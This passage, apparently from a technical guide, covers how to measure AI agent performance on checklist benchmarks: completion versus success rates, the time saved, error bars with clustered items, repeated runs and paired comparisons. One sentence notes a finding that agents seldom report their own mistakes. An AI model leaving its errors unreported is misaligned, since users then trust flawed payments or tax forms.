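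Interlock describes a task by three kinds of relation, which also fit the invoice example. "Grounding" connects a decision to its evidence, so the amount in a workbook row has to match the attached invoice. "Coupling" is a condition on several results together, such as that the total must equal the sum of the three rows. "Realization" connects a decision to every place that must reflect it, so a correct amount also has to appear in the PDF. A checklist that tests each document separately could miss a broken relation or credit several documents that repeat the same wrong figure.

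The generated tasks are long, with a median of 17 source files and 30 criteria. A judge agent inspects the finished files and can write scripts to check them. It accepts a run only if the run meets every mandatory requirement and any separate quality threshold. The system also calculates a partial score but doesn't use it to select runs for training data.

In one task, the Qwen3.6-27B model had to plan a network of vehicle chargers. In its first attempt, it correctly calculated that an electrical panel had 53 kW to spare, then assigned 88.5 kW to it. That plan met 35 of 44 criteria, or 80%. A second attempt corrected the panel's load and met 41 of 44, or 93%, but provided only 462 kWh for vehicles that needed 612 kWh. Neither plan was ready to use, because the errors, though a small share of the checklist, concerned the purpose of the whole plan.

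A run with a perfect score can still contain such an error. In a payroll task, the judge passed all 29 criteria, but a separate audit by the team found that the agent had withheld 19.5% tax on a payment when the rule required 22%. On $96 of gross pay, it recorded net pay of $77.28 instead of $74.88. The judge's failure to catch this affected the success rate as much as the completion rate.

Hao and colleagues then trained the model on its own accepted runs and tested it on outside benchmarks, including AutomationBench, which counts finished business tasks, and Harvey LAB, which counts the criteria met in legal work. They compared this with training on runs accepted by a weaker, text-only judge and on demonstrations from another project, ClawGym.

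| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | AutomationBench: tasks passed | Harvey LAB: criteria passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 74.0% |
| ClawGym demonstrations | 9.0% | 75.0% |
| Interlock runs accepted by the text-only judge | 13.2% | 75.3% |
| Interlock runs accepted by the judge agent | 18.3% | 77.9% |

All three kinds of training raised the share of criteria met, but only training on the runs accepted by the judge agent raised the share of tasks finished. Training with the text-only judge lowered the number of tasks finished by about seven out of 600, which may be due to chance. Training with ClawGym lowered it by about 32, and a second Qwen model had the same pattern.

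The two columns come from different benchmarks, so the type of work, rather than the measure, may explain the difference. The experiment also included no model trained on partial credit, so it can't show whether such training teaches agents to collect easy items. Still, a developer who looked only at the legal criteria would have missed the decline elsewhere.

### Choosing a measure

The list of checklist items is the most useful for diagnosis, followed by the average completion rate of failed runs. A low average suggests that the agent goes wrong early or can't operate one of the programs, while a high average suggests that it needs better checking at the end. Opus 4.7, for instance, spent under 2% of its effort in OSWorld 2.0 on recovering from errors and roughly 3% on repairing them.

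In WindowsWorld, the gap between completion and success rates is large for office-productivity roles and smaller for technical roles. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gap to agents' trouble with coordination and consistency late in the task.

Interlock adds a measure for multi-application work called the follow-through rate, which is the share of correct decisions for which the agent also completed every required follow-up action. If an agent books ten flights correctly but updates both the schedule and the budget for only six of them, its follow-through rate is 60%. An ordinary completion rate would count those missing updates together with wrongly booked flights.

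The completion rate is the better measure for ranking weak agents. Given screenshots and a text description of the interface, no model had a success rate above 14% on WindowsWorld's hardest feasible tasks, but completion rates ranged from 2% to 39%. In MacAgentBench, two versions of UI-TARS each finished two of the multi-application tasks (1.4%), but the larger version completed 12.9% of the checklist items and the smaller one 8.9%.

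Completion rates this low need to be corrected for the credit an idle agent would get, which is 4.9% on those MacAgentBench tasks. After the correction, the two UI-TARS models score 8.4% and 4.2%, so the larger model completed about twice as much real work. For agents that finish a fair share of the tasks, a ranking should include both completion and end-to-end success rates, because a lead in completion rate may come entirely from partial credit on failed runs.

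When deciding whether to deploy an agent, the success rate should come first because most users want the finished result. The completion rate matters more when someone can use more of the unfinished work. Suppose a task takes 96 minutes by hand, roughly the median in OSWorld 2.0, and checking the agent's result takes 15 minutes. The table shows the average time a person would spend per task in two extreme cases. In the first, the person redoes every failed task from the start. In the second, the person keeps all the completed items, and the remaining work is proportional to the missing credit.

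| Agent | Failed tasks redone from the start | All partial work usable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 68 minutes | 36 minutes |

If partial work is useless, using GPT-5.5 takes more time than it saves, and Opus 4.8 saves about five minutes. If all partial work is usable, both save more than half an hour. The blind users in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues found partial work usable in some cases and useless in others, so the actual time saved is probably somewhere in between and depends on the task.

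This estimate also assumes that the person finds every error, which is optimistic because Artificial Analysis found that agents seldom report their own mistakes. An unnoticed error in a payment or a tax form can cost far more than the time the agent saved is worth, so a company also needs to know how bad the failures are and how easily its staff would catch them.

The overall success rate can also be misleading if a company's tasks are longer than the benchmark's. In the June results for *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none finished any longer task, although partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high. Newer models probably do better, but a company whose tasks take three hours should look for a success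 rate on tasks of that length or run a trial on its own tasks.

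## Reporting the score: repeated runs and uncertainty

Some agents in the last section differed by only one completed task. A different set of tasks, or a second run on the same set, could have reversed their order. Scores therefore need error bars, but many benchmarks publish none. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for agents that curate scientific databases, lists OSWorld, WebArena and SWE-bench among the influential benchmarks that report single figures without confidence intervals.

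Checklists also make it easy to get the error bar wrong, because they produce many yes/no results that look like separate observations.

### Why 225 items are not 225 observations

The standard error is roughly how far a score would typically move if the evaluator drew a fresh set of similar tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. For n independent yes/no results with an average of p,

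standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Zhou and colleagues tested their phone agent on 25 tasks, and it completed 75.7% of the items. Taking nine items per task as a round figure gives 225 items and a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. (Most of the tasks have eight items, so the true total is probably nearer 208, but this barely changes the results.)

That calculation is too optimistic because items in the same task tend to pass or fail together. An agent that never reaches the Notes app misses "Opened Notes", "Created a new note" and the written summary. Once the first item fails, the other two add almost no information.

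The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if items in the same task are no more alike than items from different tasks, and 1 if all the items in a task pass or fail together. With m items per task, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If we assume ρ is 0.4, the factor is 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 4.2, raising it from 2.9 to 5.9 points, and the 95% interval widens from 70–81% to 64–87%.

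| Assumed ρ | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 points | 225 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 points | 87 |
| 0.4 | 5.9 points | 54 |
| 0.6 | 6.9 points | 39 |
| 1 | 8.6 points | 25 |

The correlation may be higher than 0.4. On MacAgentBench's multi-application tasks, GPT-5.4's completion rate of 64.1% and success rate of 48.6% imply a correlation of about 0.6, if every task has four items and the tasks differ only in difficulty.

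An evaluator with the full results doesn't need to assume a correlation. It is simpler to calculate each task's completion rate, then divide the standard deviation of those 25 rates by √25 to get the standard error. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biology data, takes this approach, averaging three runs of each task and calculating the interval across the task averages. With only 25 tasks, the 95% interval should extend 2.06 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

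The agent's success rate of 76% has a standard error of 8.5 points because it comes from only 25 yes/no results. The completion rate is more precise because partial scores vary less between tasks than scores of 0 and 1, which is an advantage of checklists for small benchmarks.

### Tasks that come from the same template

Tasks can overlap too. MacAgentBench's 140 multi-application tasks, for example, come from 35 originals, or seeds, with four variants each. An agent that can't set a due date in Reminders will probably fail all four variants of a task that needs one. The seed is therefore the unit to count, for the same reason that the task is a better unit than the item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to paraphrased questions, resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

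Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a test whose 2,500 maths questions are translations of 250 originals. The standard error was 0.86 points when every question was treated as independent and 1.62 when translations of the same question were grouped.

For MacAgentBench, Fu and colleagues report how often an agent solved a task at least once in four attempts and how often it solved the task all four times. Each of these rates corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 169 seeds, so the "attempts" appear to be the four variants of a seed, not repeats of an identical task.

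| Agent, with OpenClaw | Solved at least once in four | Average success rate | Solved all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 73.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 60.7% | 38.5% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the two models can solve a similar range of tasks but that Claude does so far more consistently. If Claude had the same 73.7% chance on every task, it would solve all four variants of only about 30% of the seeds. It actually did so for 58.6%, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between variants. This multiplies the variance of the success rate by 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. If the same correlation holds for the multi-application tasks, the standard error of Claude's 63.6% success rate there is 6.8 points instead of 4.1.

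### Running the same task again

Agents also give different results when they repeat the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved roughly four tasks in ten in some runs but not others.

Repeated runs differ partly because the screen changes between them. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) points to clocks, notifications and loading times, which can change the agent's next action and eventually its whole sequence of actions. A stable average can hide this variation. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed result, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

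Zhou and colleagues tried to make their results reproducible by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0. This is unlikely to be enough. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents in 12 configurations, running each configuration ten times on 500 software tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation, and it lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. It is better to test an agent several times at the temperature it will normally use.

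The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the 5% significance level, but only 2 for a five-point one. Smaller benchmarks need more runs. If agents varied as much per task on OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks, the same calculation would give about 41 runs for two points and 7 for five. Completion rates usually vary less than success rates, so they should need fewer runs.

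Evaluators can summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a task solved in 6 of 10 runs, pass@4 is 99.5% and pass^4 is 7.1%. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, while pass^k suits an agent that works unattended.

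More runs do not make up for having few tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise between runs from the noise in the choice of tasks, and only the first shrinks with repetition. For n tasks with K runs each, Miller gives

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / K) / n

In Miller's example, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each task four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of the single-run variance.

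Reports should therefore state what each error bar covers. Under the conference checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, authors should name the source of variation and explain the calculation. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) is a good example because it reports one standard error for reruns of the same tasks and another for variation across tasks and runs.

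### Whether the same items fail each time

A checklist also lets the evaluator compare runs item by item. Suppose two agents each do the invoice task four times. The numbers in brackets are the items they miss.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Never sends the email (7, 8) | Never sends the email (7, 8) |
| Run 2 | Never sends the email (7, 8) | Overwrites an older row and states the wrong total (4, 8) |
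| Run 3 | Never sends the email (7, 8) | Mistypes an amount (3, 6, 8) |
| Run 4 | Never sends the email (7, 8) | Exports the PDF before adding the rows (6) |
| Average completion rate | 75% | 75% |
| Items met at least once | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Items met every time | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Both agents have a success rate of zero and the same completion rate. But Agent A apparently can't send email, and a user who knows this can send the message themselves and rely on the agent for the rest. Agent B can do every part of the task but needs someone to check all of its work. A developer might help Agent B by adding a final review step, but that wouldn't help Agent A if its mail tool is broken.

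Few benchmarks publish this comparison, although it can be made from existing runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include recurring failures as well as success across runs.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, Zhou and colleagues' agent completed 75.7% of the items and the next-best agent completed 61.2%. If ρ is 0.4 for both, their standard errors are 5.9 and 6.7 points. If the two scores are also unrelated, the standard error of their difference is √(5.9² + 6.7²) = 8.9 points. The 14.5-point lead is only 1.6 times that standard error, so it could be due to chance.

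But both agents did the same 25 tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by taking the difference between the agents' scores on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences. If we also assume a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' task scores, the standard error falls to 6.3 points. The lead is then 2.3 times the standard error, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lead was only 2.9 points, about half a standard error even with pairing.

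The success rates are less convincing. With Gemini, the new agent succeeded on 19 tasks and its rival on 14. Only tasks where the two had different results help show which is better. The evidence for the new agent would be strongest if there were exactly five such tasks and it succeeded on all of them. If the agents were equally good, all five would favor the same agent 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of the time. So the 20-point lead in success rate can't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whatever the individual results were.

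Wang shows how much pairing can help detect a difference on a larger test, comparing two versions of a model on 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five neighbouring training checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

A bootstrap is another way to get the interval. It imitates drawing new sets of tasks by resampling the existing ones:

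1. For each task, average each agent's completion rate over its runs and subtract one average from the other.
2. Put tasks from the same seed into one group. If there are no variants, each task is its own group.
3. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
4. Average the differences over all the tasks drawn.
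5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% form the confidence interval.

The bootstrap keeps all the items and runs of a task together, so it accounts for their correlation without an estimate of ρ. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula gives much the same answer. It is more useful for measures such as the average completion of failed runs, because the number of failed runs also changes from one sample to the next. With only 25 or 35 groups, bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too narrow. Evaluators who don't want to write the code can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

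### What to report

The table lists what readers need to interpret a completion rate, with Claude Opus 4.6 on MacAgentBench's multi-application tasks as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Completion rate and success rate | 75.0% and 63.6%, with OpenClaw |
| Definition of success | Every item passes |
| Items per task | 2 to 7, with an average of 4.1 |
| Weights | Equal within each task |
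| Checker and its error rates | Programs; the team's review of this agent's logs found no errors |
| Idle-agent baseline | 4.9%, from two pairings that could not act |
| Step budget | 50 |
| Tasks, seeds and runs | 140 tasks from 35 seeds, apparently with one run of each task |
| Uncertainty | No interval in the results table; the rough estimate above gives a standard error of 6.8 points for the success rate |
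| Benchmark version | The original 2026 release, on macOS Tahoe 26 |
| Per-item results | Part of the run records that the team releases |

The step budget and version are easy to leave out of a report, but they can affect the score more than the choice of agent does. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on OSWorld 2.0 tripled with a larger step budget.

Per-item results are the most valuable entry if space is short, because readers can calculate many of the others from them. They can apply different weights, remove a faulty item, group the variants by seed, or make a paired comparison with an agent built after the benchmark came out.
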